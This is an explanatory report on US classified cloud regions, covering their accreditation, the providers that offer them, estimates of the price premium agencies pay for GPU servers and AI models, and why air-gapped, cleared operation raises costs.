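# What classified cloud regions cost, and whether frontier AI can run in them

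## What is a classified cloud region?

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers, disconnected from the internet, that a commercial provider runs for the US government's Secret or Top Secret work. Agencies choose computing services from a catalog and rent them as needed, much as companies do in the public cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened the first one in 2014, a year after winning the intelligence agencies' C2S cloud contract. Microsoft, Oracle and Google now sell classified computing too.

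The cost and supply of this computing matter more now that agencies want to use the most capable AI models on classified material. AI developers who fear theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might also want a building designed to keep out foreign intelligence services. Most classified prices are unpublished, so outsiders have to infer them from contract terms, a few list prices, award totals, providers' claims and estimates, which are not equally reliable.

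AWS uses "region" to mean a group of several Availability Zones. Each zone is made up of separate data centers with their own redundant power and networking, so that an application can keep running if a building is lost.

### Secret, Top Secret and the Impact Levels

Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials classify information by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Reading it requires a clearance at that level and a work-related need to know. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is material from intelligence sources and methods that agencies keep in separate compartments. It is not a fourth level, but a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs admission to each compartment. Providers usually write the combination as TS/SCI. Special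 access programs work similarly outside intelligence, for example in some weapons projects.

The Defense Department has a second scale, which applies only to cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, maintains the scale. This report uses the version in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Impact Level 2 (IL2) covers public information and other unclassified material of low sensitivity. IL4 covers "controlled unclassified information", which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard. IL5 covers the same kind of information when its owner wants stronger protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers Confidential and Secret information.

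DISA's Impact Levels stop at Secret. A Top Secret region has no Impact Level because other department policies cover everything above Secret.

### From a commercial region to a Top Secret one

Microsoft sells four clouds to US government customers: Azure, Azure Government, Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret. AWS has the same four levels. It opened its government region, GovCloud, in 2011. In the table below, the first three rows are based on DISA's rules and the Top Secret row is based on the providers' own descriptions.

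| Type of region | Network | Staff with access | Building | Permitted customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial (IL2) | Internet | Any nationality | Ordinary data center with moderate physical controls | Anyone |
| Government (IL4, IL5) | Internet or private links; most Defense Department users come in through the department's unclassified network | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" | Moderate physical controls at IL4, high at IL5 | IL4: federal, state, local and tribal governments and firms that support them. IL5: federal agencies and their contractors |
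| Secret (IL6) | SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, or other approved circuits | US citizens, with a Secret clearance as the minimum | Facility approved for classified processing | Federal agencies on Secret networks, and contractors doing Secret work for them |
| Top Secret | Top Secret networks such as JWICS, which the intelligence agencies use | Cleared US citizens | Facility that meets ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' building standard | Intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and approved partners |

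Government regions differ less from commercial ones than you might expect from their names. Many customers reach them over the internet, and their staff may include permanent residents as well as citizens. DISA's guide is inconsistent about who may share hardware at IL5. One passage allows logical separation (by software) from other unclassified customers. Another, in a section marked as under review, requires physical separation from the public and from state and local governments.

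The rules change most at the Secret level, where DISA requires dedicated infrastructure in a closed, self-contained environment, including the systems the provider uses to manage the machines. DISA's separation rules also cover the room at this level, whereas at lower levels they cover only the hardware and the network. A provider must have at least five people who have passed the most thorough grade of background investigation, and even janitors need an investigation or an escort to enter the server rooms. The company also needs a facility clearance, which requires its top managers to hold clearances.

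Only a provider under contract to a federal department may offer an IL6 service, so DISA does not regard such a service as commercially available. It does, however, expect the infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial one. Much of the argument over price arises because a classified region has much the same design as a commercial one, but far fewer people may buy, enter or repair it.

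According to an Oracle data sheet (2024), the company's classified regions are air-gapped, with no link to the internet or to Oracle's internal networks. Software updates come in from networks of lower classification through controlled gateways called cross-domain systems. Data can leave only after the customer authorizes its release and someone sanitizes it. Engineers at headquarters cannot log in to fix faults, so cleared staff in dedicated operations centers have to do it.

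Secret and Top Secret regions use different networks and have different approving authorities, but their buildings may meet the same standard. Microsoft houses its Azure Government Secret and Top Secret regions in ICD 705 facilities, and Oracle does the same for its Secret and Top Secret regions.

The customer list widened a little on June 30, 2026, when AWS opened its Secret cloud to industry (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). Contractors could already use IL6 services to run a Secret system for the Defense Department. The new offering is meant to let cleared companies build and test their own products at the Secret level (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*). Access still depends on personnel clearances, facility approvals and technical controls, so an ordinary technology company cannot simply sign up.

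### How a region gets its accreditation

Accreditation for Defense Department work up to Secret starts with FedRAMP, the government-wide program for checking the security of cloud services. DISA adds controls for national security systems and for classified data to FedRAMP's High set. FedRAMP renamed its levels in 2026, and High, the name used in DISA's guide, is now Class D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The intelligence agencies use Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), which covers managing the security risks of information systems. Providers often seek approval under both regimes for the same region.

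The next step is the assessment. DISA requires a provider applying at IL4 or above to have a sponsor inside the Defense Department. An independent assessor then tests the provider's controls and writes a report. If the provider's Secret data centers are outside a military site, DISA validates the report jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also handles the facility clearance.

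A named DISA official, called the authorizing official, then weighs the remaining risk and grants a "provisional authorization" if that risk is acceptable. The authorization covers one specific cloud service, not the whole company or a building. The official can revoke it, and wants six months' warning of any change in the provider's ownership.

The customer agency still has to approve its own system. Its authorizing official reviews the provisional authorization and what the agency has built on the cloud, then accepts the risk in an "authority to operate". AWS describes its provisional authorization as reusable, which shortens this stage.

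For nuclear weapons work, the customer's approval came late. Information on weapon design is "Restricted Data", a category with its own statute and access rules. On June 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced that an environment it had set up with AWS was the first cloud with enterprise authorization for Secret/Restricted Data. By then, AWS had been running a Secret region for more than eight years.

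Approval of a region does not cover every product in the provider's catalog. Azure Government Secret had more than 35 services in early 2020 and 73 by August 2021, when Azure Government Top Secret opened with just over 60. Under DISA's rules, a finished software service that runs on an approved platform inherits the platform's controls but needs its own provisional authorization. An AI model offered as a service needs one too.

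### What each provider offers

The AWS dates below are mostly openings. Those for the other companies are approvals, or the announcement of them.

| Provider | Secret | Top Secret | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Secret Region, 2017; Secret-West, October 2025 | Top Secret-East, 2014; Top Secret-West, 2021 | Full regions |
| Microsoft | Azure Government Secret, March 2020, after a temporary approval in December 2019 | Azure Government Top Secret, August 2021 | Full regions |
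| Oracle | National Security Regions, April 2024 | National Security Regions, February 2022 (Defense Department) and August 2023 (intelligence agencies) | Full regions |
| Google | Google Distributed Cloud, April 2024 (intelligence agencies) and May 2025 (Defense Department) | Google Distributed Cloud, April 2024 | Air-gapped installations |

For years, AWS was the only provider in the Top Secret cloud market. *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* gives the full sequence of the company's classified regions. The Defense Department granted AWS IL6 approval in November 2017, according to FedScoop. AWS's two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart. Secret customers also gained a second region when AWS announced on October 22, 2025 that Secret-West was live (AWS 2025).

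A contract partly explains Microsoft's timeline. In October 2019 Microsoft won JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud award that gave it 180 days to qualify for Secret work and 270 days for Top Secret. It received temporary Secret approval two months later, and Nextgov's *Microsoft Upgrades Classified Cloud Offering* (2020) reported regular approval the following March, along with a third Secret region. Washington Technology's *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'* (2021) dates the Top Secret announcement to August 16, 2021, some 22 months after the award. Amazon's legal protest had frozen the contract in the meantime, so that gap probably overstates how long accreditation takes.

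Oracle's record is a cleaner measure, but it is only one case. Oracle (2020) announced the company's National Security Regions in September 2020, and Oracle (2022) reported their first Top Secret approval, for Air Force data, 17 months later. The intelligence agencies did not give their approval until August 2023, according to Oracle (2023). Three Secret regions followed in April 2024, so Oracle reached Top Secret before Secret.

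Google also received its approvals out of order. Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval for Top Secret work across the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, but for Secret work only in the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department approved Google for Secret work (IL6) 13 months later, on May 28, 2025.

Google's product differs from a region. SiliconANGLE (2024) described it as a miniature Google Cloud that an organization puts in its own data center, and Banasik and Byrd (2024), in *Defending sovereign workloads*, call it a disconnected private cloud. Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*, writes that Google can also run the system in its own data centers, which makes the distinction less clear. The range extends down to an appliance in a rugged carrying case. The distinction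 still matters for AI work because many agencies can draw on a region's shared machines, while an installation offers only the hardware someone has placed in it.

### Two meanings of "premium"

The extra cost of classified computing can refer to either of two quantities. The list premium is the percentage by which an item's catalog price in a classified region exceeds its commercial catalog price. The effective premium compares what classified buyers pay per unit of useful computing, after discounts, with what a large commercial buyer pays.

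The list premium and the effective premium can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server lists at $10 an hour in both kinds of region. A large commercial buyer negotiates 30 percent off and uses the server for 80 percent of the hours it pays for, so each hour of use costs $7 ÷ 0.8, or $8.75. An agency pays the full $10 and uses its server half the time, so each hour of use costs $20. The list premium is zero, but the effective premium is about 129 percent, and it would be higher if the agency's server had older chips that did less work in an hour.

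Oracle promises in its data sheet that classified computing will cost the same as in its commercial regions. This is the provider's claim about list prices, and it doesn't establish what premium agencies actually pay. Discounts can reduce that premium. The AWS announcements that Konkel covered in June 2026 included up to $1 billion in cloud credits for intelligence agencies, which would lower what those agencies pay without changing list prices.

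### Serving a model and training one

Serving means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The provider carries the weights across the air gap once for each new version and loads them onto a server, or a small group of servers for a very large model. Each copy works independently, so an agency can start with one and add more as demand grows, and the copies can be in different buildings.

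Training produces a model's weights. For a frontier model, thousands of chips or more work on a single job for weeks or months, and they exchange results so often that they need very fast links between them. The training data and every software fix the job needs also have to cross the air gap. Adapting an existing model to classified data is also training, but usually on a far smaller scale. Palmer's May 2025 statement that Google's Gemini models were available at IL6 and Top Secret was about serving. A region that can comfortably serve a model may hold only a small fraction of the chips needed to train the next one.

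## How much more do buyers pay?

In unclassified government regions, list premiums run from about 4 percent for recent AI servers to about 70 percent for storage. Secret and Top Secret prices are mostly in catalogs that outsiders cannot open, so any figure for the classified premium is an estimate. Discounts probably affect that premium more than list prices do. An agency that rents an AI server by the hour at the ordinary commercial list price pays about 1.6 times as much as a company that commits to the same server for a year, and 2.3 times as much as one that commits for three years. Both figures assume that the company keeps its server busy.

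### Commercial and government list prices

AWS publishes prices for the same products in its commercial regions and in GovCloud, its unclassified government region. The table below starts with August 2026 prices for short reservations of servers with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. These prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The price of using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* and is from the same month. AWS charges for models by the token, which is a word or a piece of one.

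The prices for ordinary servers and storage come from third-party sites and aren't clearly dated. The GovCloud server price is from Cloud Mercato's *m5.xlarge by Amazon Web Services*, the commercial server price is from ec2db, and both storage prices are from Enterprise Storage Forum. The Azure row shows the software charge for a data-analysis service in August 2025, from Microsoft's *Fast and highly scalable data exploration service*.

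| Item | Commercial US region | Government region | List premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, per hour | $112.32 | $117.00 (GovCloud) | 4.2% | AWS |
| Server with 8 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, per hour | $98.84 | $102.96 (GovCloud) | 4.2% | AWS |
| GPT-5.4, per million input / output tokens | $2.75 / $16.50 | $3.30 / $19.80 (GovCloud) | 20% | AWS |
| Small general-purpose server (m5.xlarge), per hour | $0.192 | $0.24 (GovCloud) | 25% | ec2db, Cloud Mercato |
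| Azure Data Explorer software, per processor core | $0.110 | $0.138 (Azure Government) | 25% | Microsoft |
| Standard storage, per gigabyte per month | $0.023 | $0.039 (GovCloud) | 70% | Enterprise Storage Forum |

The GPU rows matter most for AI, and the premium in them is small compared with other price differences. In August 2026, a server with eight H100s, an older NVIDIA chip, cost 10 percent more to reserve in Virginia than in Tokyo or London. AWS also resets these rates as supply and demand change. In Ohio, the price of the same server rose 32 percent, from $31.46 an hour in March 2025 to $41.53 in August 2026. AWS planned another reset for October 2026, so the prices in the table may have changed.

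An agency that can choose its provider could gain or lose far more from that choice than from a 4 percent government markup. In April 2026, an eight-H100 AWS server in Virginia cost $55.04 an hour on demand, meaning with no commitment, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*. Azure's equivalent cost $98.32, or 79 percent more, according to Holori's *Azure standard nd96isrh100 v5 Price*.

The 20 percent premium on GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret. AWS also charges 20 percent more for NVIDIA's Nemotron models in GovCloud, but it charges the same price for the largest Nemotron in Mumbai, Ireland and Milan as in GovCloud. In London it charges over 50 percent more than in its main US regions. Security rules can't explain these overseas prices, so they may not explain much of the GovCloud premium either.

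Comparing prices for the same model also leaves out the delay before new models reach government regions. In August 2026, GPT-5.4 was the only OpenAI frontier model that AWS priced for GovCloud. Commercial customers could also buy the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, at $2.20 per million input tokens and $13.20 per million output tokens. GovCloud customers paid 50 percent more per token for GPT-5.4 than commercial customers paid for GPT-5.6 Terra.

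The 25 percent premium may be high for ordinary servers. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)* compares average prices for a common set of server types and shows that region costing 10.0 percent more than the cheapest AWS region. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)* shows a 17.8 percent difference for the eastern region. The two regions rank 17th and 27th from cheapest among AWS's 36, so several commercial regions cost more than either. The comparison can include only server types that GovCloud offers, which were 772 of AWS's 1,424 in the west and 561 in the east.

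Storage has the largest premium, though its size depends on the commercial region used for comparison. The GovCloud premium falls to 50 percent when compared with Northern California, which charges $0.026 per gigabyte.

Suppose an AI customer spends 80 percent of its commercial cloud bill on GPU servers, 10 percent on ordinary servers and 10 percent on storage. At the premiums in the table, the same purchases in GovCloud would cost about 13 percent more, and storage would account for over half of the increase. These shares are invented, and a customer that stores a lot of imagery or video would pay a higher premium overall.

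### Why GovCloud is weak evidence about Secret prices

GovCloud resembles a commercial region more than a Secret one, and its customers include state governments and private contractors. A Secret region has to meet stricter requirements and has far fewer customers to share the cost. If providers set prices to recover their costs, the price increase from GovCloud to Secret should be larger than the increase from commercial to GovCloud.

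Contracts, however, push prices down. The Defense Department buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a $9 billion contract signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. JWCC requires providers to charge their commercial prices at every classification level. A provider that follows this rule strictly would charge less for a Secret server than GovCloud's public price for the same server, and would have to absorb the extra cost or recover it elsewhere.

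The GovCloud premium is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the Secret premium. But it shows that a provider can set very different markups on different products in the same region, so even a leaked or published Secret price for storage would reveal little about the price of a GPU server.

### Prices inside the classified catalogs

The JWCC contracts do not show how much more buyers pay. Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support office, has released a copy of one that lists Secret cloud services as a separate line item with a unit price of "UNDEFINED". The prices are in a separate JWCC catalog, which providers can revise without rewriting the contract.

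Microsoft's JWCC catalog, which it updates monthly, covers its Commercial, Government, Secret and Top Secret regions. To see the prices, a buyer must have a Common Access Card (the Defense Department's identity card) or contact the company. Microsoft calls this pricing "exclusive", which suggests that JWCC customers may not pay the public price even for unclassified services. If so, the public Azure Government premium may not apply to them.

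In its marketing for JWCC, Oracle repeats its promise of consistent prices across classification levels. It also says it charges no egress fees (fees for moving data out of a cloud) at the higher levels. The pricing promise is plausible for list prices because JWCC already requires parity, and cleared buyers with access to the catalog could check it.

Oracle also claims that its prices for computing, storage and networking are "up to 50–80% lower" than those of other major providers. This figure compares providers, so it doesn't measure the premium for classification. It is also a best case, and Oracle does not identify the products or rivals it compared. The egress waiver is probably worth less to classified customers than to commercial ones, since an air gap and release reviews already limit how much data leaves.

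### What awards reveal

Award totals indicate how much classified computing the government buys. Individual purchases under the JWCC contract, called task orders, had reached $2.7 billion when George Lamb, a cloud official in the Defense Department's Office of the Chief Information Officer, spoke at a conference covered by MeriTalk (2025). Lamb said about 50 percent of that was for unclassified work, about 30 percent for classified work and "the remaining 10 percent" for Top Secret, which adds up to only 90 percent.

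By "classified" Lamb presumably meant Secret. If so, Secret orders since the contract began in late 2022 came to about $810 million, and Top Secret orders to about $270 million. If the missing 10 percent was all Top Secret, the Top Secret total would double to $540 million. Secret and Top Secret orders together would therefore come to roughly $1.1 billion to $1.35 billion.

JWCC covers only part of the market. At the time, the department required it for Top Secret work but not for Secret or unclassified work, and Lamb said there was "a lot more out there". The intelligence agencies have their own contract, C2E, so the small Top Secret share in Lamb's figures doesn't mean that the government as a whole buys little Top Secret computing.

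Individual orders can be large. In 2026 the Missile Defense Agency gave AWS a JWCC order worth $397.6 million over two and a half years, according to OrangeSlices' *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). AWS was the only bidder. The order covers unclassified work at IL5, Secret work at IL6, Top Secret work and special access programs. The agency can use it for servers, storage, databases, networking, cross-domain transfers, AI tools and technical support.

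Such an award gives no unit price because it isn't broken down by product and classification level. The order averages $159 million a year. At the GovCloud reservation rate of August 2026, a server with eight B300 GPUs would cost about $1.02 million to run for a year. If the agency spent all its money on those servers, it could keep about 155 of them running, or some 1,240 GPUs. It could also spend almost everything on databases and support and rent no GPUs. The agency could therefore be renting a few Secret servers at a high price or many at a low one.

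Even the size of an award can be ambiguous. In November 2024 the Army placed a JWCC order with AWS for computing and storage at IL4, IL5 and IL6, again with one bidder. The Defense Department announced it as a $158 million contract. HigherGov's *HC105023D0005-W519TC25FA004* puts its potential value at $886 million, about 15 times the $59.7 million the Army had obligated by September 30, 2025. An obligation is a binding commitment of funds, so it is the closest of these figures to actual spending.

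The same problem could affect the JWCC total. The Army order would be about a third of the $2.7 billion if counted at its potential value, but about 2 percent if counted by obligations. MeriTalk describes the total as task orders awarded, which doesn't show how much the department had spent.

Japan could provide another total price. It is considering an air-gapped government cloud, partly so that the United States can share more sensitive material with Japan. Oracle was the front-runner in July 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud*. The Japanese government had not decided and might split the work among several companies. A contract price would probably combine construction, staff and years of service, so dividing it by the number of servers would overstate the cost of renting one more server.

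### Discounts for commitment

Large commercial customers seldom need to pay the on-demand price. On AWS, an eight-H100 server is 37 percent cheaper with a one-year commitment and 57 percent cheaper with a three-year commitment, according to Holori's April 2026 prices. A plan that lets the customer switch to other kinds of server saves 21 or 27 percent. On Azure, Holori lists savings of 36 percent for one year and 56 percent for three on a comparable H100 server. Companies that rent thousands of GPUs at a time probably negotiate better terms privately.

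Azure also sells spare capacity to customers who accept that they may lose the machine at short notice. Its H100 server cost $18.17 an hour on these terms, 82 percent below the on-demand price. This suits work that can stop and restart but is a poor fit for a service that analysts need all day.

Government customers can also get discounts for commitment. In GovCloud, a small general-purpose server costs 34 percent less with a one-year commitment and 55 percent less with a three-year one, according to Holori's *m7i.large*. These savings are close to commercial discounts on GPU servers, and they can outweigh the regional premium. By Cloud Mercato's figures, an agency with a three-year commitment pays $0.110 an hour for the m5.xlarge server in the table, while a commercial customer with no commitment pays $0.192.

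Customers of AWS's Secret Region gained a similar option on July 30, 2025, when AWS (2025) introduced Savings Plans there. The customer commits to a steady amount of computing for one or three years and saves up to 79 percent on servers. Any use above the committed amount is charged at the on-demand price. The announcement doesn't give the Secret Region prices to which the discount applies. The saving on a GPU server could be far below 79 percent, because AWS's discounts vary with the type of server and plan.

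Still, the Savings Plans are the best public evidence on what Secret customers can pay. An agency using AWS can pay less than the on-demand price if its contract and budget let it commit that far ahead. Estimates that assume no discount for Secret customers now apply only to agencies that cannot commit or choose not to.

Credits also lower the bill. The credit offer to intelligence agencies that Konkel reported in June 2026 was worth up to $1 billion, more than three times the roughly $270 million of Top Secret orders that Lamb's split implies for JWCC. However, the intelligence agencies buy mainly through C2E, and their total spending is secret. An agency that paid a fifth of its bill with credits would in effect get 20 percent off until the credits ran out. The price after that is unknown, so credits are a poor guide to the long-run cost of classified computing.

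### Calculating the effective premium

To calculate the effective premium, let m be the list premium in the classified region, and d the discount that a commercial customer gets for committing. If the commercial list price is P, the agency pays P × (1 + m) on demand and the company pays P × (1 − d). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of their prices:

(1 + m) ÷ (1 − d)

If a company gets a 40 percent discount, a figure chosen only for illustration, an agency that pays full list price with no premium pays 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 times, what the company pays. That is an effective premium of 67 percent. With a 25 percent list premium, the agency pays 2.08 times what the company pays, an effective premium of 108 percent.

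The next table replaces the illustrative discount with Holori's unrounded published prices for an AWS server with eight H100s. No public source gives m for a Secret GPU server, so the rows use three possible values: zero, as JWCC's parity rule requires; the GovCloud premium for GPU servers; and the GovCloud premium for ordinary servers.

| List premium (m) | Agency's price relative to a one-year commercial commitment | Agency's price relative to a three-year commercial commitment |
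|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.59 times | 2.31 times |
| 4.2% | 1.65 times | 2.41 times |
| 25% | 1.98 times | 2.89 times |

The commercial discount affects the ratio more than the list premium does. Going from no list premium to 25 percent raises the ratio by a quarter, while going from a one-year to a three-year commitment raises it by almost half. Azure's discounts give nearly the same ratios, 1.56 for one year and 2.28 for three years with no list premium.

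These ratios assume the agency gets no discount. With a discount of c, it pays P × (1 + m) × (1 − c). If the agency and the company get the same percentage off, the discounts cancel out and only the list premium remains. An agency that can match a commercial customer's commitment under a contract with strict parity would therefore pay no premium per hour.

The ratios also assume that the company uses every hour it pays for. A committed customer pays for idle hours, while an on-demand customer can avoid them by switching the server off. The adjusted ratio is the original multiplied by the company's utilization and divided by the agency's, where utilization is the share of paid hours that are used. If the company uses 80 percent of its paid hours and the agency uses all of its own, the ratio at parity falls from 1.59 to 1.27 for a one-year commitment and from 2.31 to 1.85 for a three-year commitment.

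An agency may pay even more if it keeps an on-demand server running between jobs, perhaps because it fears that none will be available later. If it uses half the hours it pays for, each useful hour costs it 2.54 times what the company with the one-year commitment pays, even with no list premium.

Utilization also determines whether an agency should commit. A 37 percent discount saves money only if the agency would otherwise rent the server for more than 63 percent of the hours in the year. A 57 percent discount lowers the threshold to 43 percent, but the agency has to sustain that use for three years on aging hardware. An office that has just started using AI may not be able to predict its demand that far ahead.

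An agency that rents GPU servers by the hour and switches them off when idle pays an estimated 1.3 to 2.9 times as much as a commercial customer with a long-term commitment. The low figure assumes that list prices are the same for both and that the commercial customer uses its one-year commitment 80 percent of the time. The high figure assumes that classified list prices are 25 percent higher and that the commercial customer fully uses a three-year commitment. Both figures compare identical servers. If the classified region has only older GPUs that do half as much work per hour for the same price, the ratio doubles.

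## Why does classified compute cost more to provide?

A commercial cloud provider spreads the cost of software, engineers and spare machines over customers around the world. For a classified region, it has to pay for many of these again and recover the money from a few government agencies. Much of the extra cost is roughly fixed, so it adds more per machine in a small region. Idle machines also raise the cost of a classified region, because the provider can't rent them to commercial customers. An hour of use might cost only slightly more in a large, busy classified region than in a commercial region, but it could cost several times as much in a small classified region that is half idle.

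The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, part of Microsoft's JWCC contract, is the most detailed public list of what providers must do. It does not include costs for these duties, so the region costs below are illustrative.

### A second copy of the cloud

When a customer requests a machine, the region's control software checks the customer's identity, finds a free server, starts it, connects storage and records the charge. Commercial regions can share parts of this software, and engineers can manage many regions from one office. An air-gapped region can't connect to any outside system, so the provider has to install and run a full copy of the software inside it. That requires servers that no customer rents and a support team that can fix faults without remote help.

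JWCC providers must offer a web portal, a programming interface, a marketplace and financial reports at each classification level. Each level also needs its own price calculator, because a cost estimate could reveal something about a classified program.

The contract also requires at least three data centers at each level within 18 months of the award. Two of them must be at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. A provider that sells at both Secret and Top Secret therefore needs six classified data centers. These can share sites with each other and with unclassified data centers, which may save on land and power connections. The provider still has to run the two levels separately.

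### Cleared staff at all hours

JWCC providers must keep their clouds running and maintained every hour of the year. One post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. An employee who works about 1,800 hours covers a fifth of that, so each post needs about five people. For a commercial region, the provider can hand work from an office in Seattle to one in Dublin at the end of the day. JWCC work generally requires US citizens with clearances that match the task:

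| Task | Clearance required |
|---|---|
| Managing the JWCC contract | TS/SCI |
| Running and supporting Secret services | Secret |
| Running and supporting Top Secret services | TS/SCI |
| Advising customers, training them and supporting portable equipment | Up to TS/SCI, depending on the work |

Staff can start with an interim clearance, and the contract requires the same of replacements. A provider that loses an engineer therefore needs another cleared person ready, or must leave the post empty while a new hire waits for clearance.

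An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor took 243 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, according to ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances. The background investigation took 97 days and the decision on its findings took 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. Both waits had grown since the first quarter, for which ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, counting the fastest 90 percent of cases.

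Official clearance times can look much shorter. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the government body that oversees vetting reform, gives averages of 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret, the fastest in over a decade, but these cover only the investigation. For the whole process, Jones cites a council figure of 205 days for Top Secret in *DCSA Processing Times*. The council's averages also combine contractors with civil servants and a large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), so the contractor figures are the better guide for a cloud company.

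All these numbers are rough. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*. A third of the inaccurate data was off by more than 20 percent. GAO examined data from fiscal 2024, so the 2026 figures may be more reliable.

Cleared engineers also cost more, though estimates of the difference are weak. ClearanceJobs' *From Secret to TS/SCI to Full Scope Poly* (2026) gives average total pay of $107,439 with a Secret clearance and $139,261 with TS/SCI, which is 30 percent more. Some of that gap probably reflects different jobs and experience, and neither figure shows what uncleared engineers earn. IBM's *Working in the security clearance world* estimates that a Secret clearance adds 5 to 15 percent to pay and a Top Secret clearance 15 to 25 percent, but describes these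 only as general trends.

The pay premium for cleared staff adds less to the cost than the need for a second team. Suppose, for illustration, that a Top Secret region has 20 posts to staff around the clock. That takes about 100 people, who would earn a total of $13.9 million a year at the TS/SCI average. If clearances raise pay by 25 percent, the premium accounts for $2.8 million of this. The provider would spend the other $11.1 million even if clearances didn't raise pay.

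Waiting for a clearance adds a one-time cost for each new hire. A TS/SCI clearance takes 243 days on average, and an engineer earns about $93,000 in that time. The employer loses less if it can find the engineer unclassified work in the meantime.

### Buildings, encryption and links

The ICD 705 building standard sets rules for walls, doors, alarms and access. A classified server room needs guards, alarms and an accreditation whether it is full or nearly empty. The costs of floor space, power and cooling grow with the number of machines, but the provider would pay those in a commercial data center too.

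Encryption devices protect classified data when it leaves the building. The Department of Defense expected to supply some of this hardware, including the devices that load secret keys, so the provider may not have to buy all of it. The provider must track each item and report an inventory every year.

The encryption devices also limit how much of the network the provider has to duplicate. Under the contract, classified infrastructure consists of the encryption devices and everything behind them. Equipment on the other side handles only encrypted data, and other customers may share it, so a provider can probably send classified traffic between sites over its ordinary long-distance fiber.

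JWCC also requires connections to the Defense Department's networks on every continent except Antarctica, with at least 40 gigabits per second of capacity on each. A provider needs these links no matter how few GPUs it has installed, although its unclassified JWCC services also need worldwide access.

### Carrying updates across the air gap

In a commercial region, an engineer can release a software fix to a few machines and withdraw it if something breaks. For a classified region, staff first package the fix with everything it depends on, because the region can't download missing parts. A cross-domain system inspects the package and passes it to the classified side, where cleared staff install and test it. If the fix fails, they may not be able to send the error logs to the engineers who wrote it, because the logs could contain classified information.

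Tests in a commercial region aren't enough, because software can behave differently without internet access. For example, a program that checks its license online may fail to start in an air-gapped region.

The cross-domain system must be ready when the classified region opens. It must follow National Security Agency (NSA) design rules, and a Defense Department risk committee must authorize it. It must then carry a steady flow of software, because JWCC providers have to submit each new commercial product for authorization at every classification level within 30 days. The same command should produce the same result at every level unless classification rules prevent it. The department aims for security fixes to reach all levels within hours of release, but the contract's minimum standard is less demanding.

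The government can direct a provider to change its infrastructure within eight hours to fix a critical vulnerability or meet a national security need. The same deadline applies to unclassified JWCC systems, but ordinary engineers can do that work remotely. In a classified region, the provider needs cleared people on shift or close by.

The department can also send NSA-certified "red teams" to attack the provider's systems at times and places of its choosing. They can play outsiders, insiders or "nearsiders", meaning people who can touch the hardware but can't reach the data. The provider has to support these tests and fix the weaknesses they expose. If the provider doesn't fully comply with the security requirements, the department can end the contract immediately, without giving it a chance to correct the problem, so providers have a strong reason to employ more than the minimum number of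 staff.

### Spare machines with few possible customers

Every cloud needs spare machines so that customers can get one quickly. Commercial providers recover some of the cost by selling idle time at a discount, as Azure does with its GPU servers. JWCC providers need a reserve too, because they must deliver classified machines at least as fast as commercial ones. Each data center must also be able to take over work from any other at its classification level. If there were three equal data centers, and two had to carry the full load when one failed, the three could normally use no more than two-thirds of their combined capacity.

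The JWCC contract limits who can use that reserve. The whole Defense Department may share a provider's classified JWCC machines, but anyone else needs approval from the responsible security authority. The provider also needs approval to reuse equipment at another classification level, even to move idle Secret servers to Top Secret work when demand jumps during a crisis.

These limits matter because a larger pool of customers usually needs proportionally less spare capacity. Suppose an office uses 100 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the provider keeps enough for the average plus two standard deviations. One office then needs 200 GPUs and uses half of them on average. If demand varies independently between offices, the standard deviation of total demand from N offices is 50 × √N. Four offices sharing a pool need 600 GPUs and use 67 percent of them on average, while 100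 offices need 11,000 and use 91 percent.

A war or terrorist attack can make many government offices busy at once, so their demand isn't fully independent. If all 100 offices' needs rose and fell together, they would need 20,000 GPUs and use only half of them on average. A commercial region is less exposed to this problem because it has a wider mix of customers.

JWCC customers pay for what they use and can stop without a penalty, which adds to the provider's risk. The 2022 contract excluded reserved machines from the catalog but allowed them to be considered later for individual task orders. AWS's Savings Plans for its Secret Region could make demand more predictable, but a JWCC customer would need a task order that permits the commitment.

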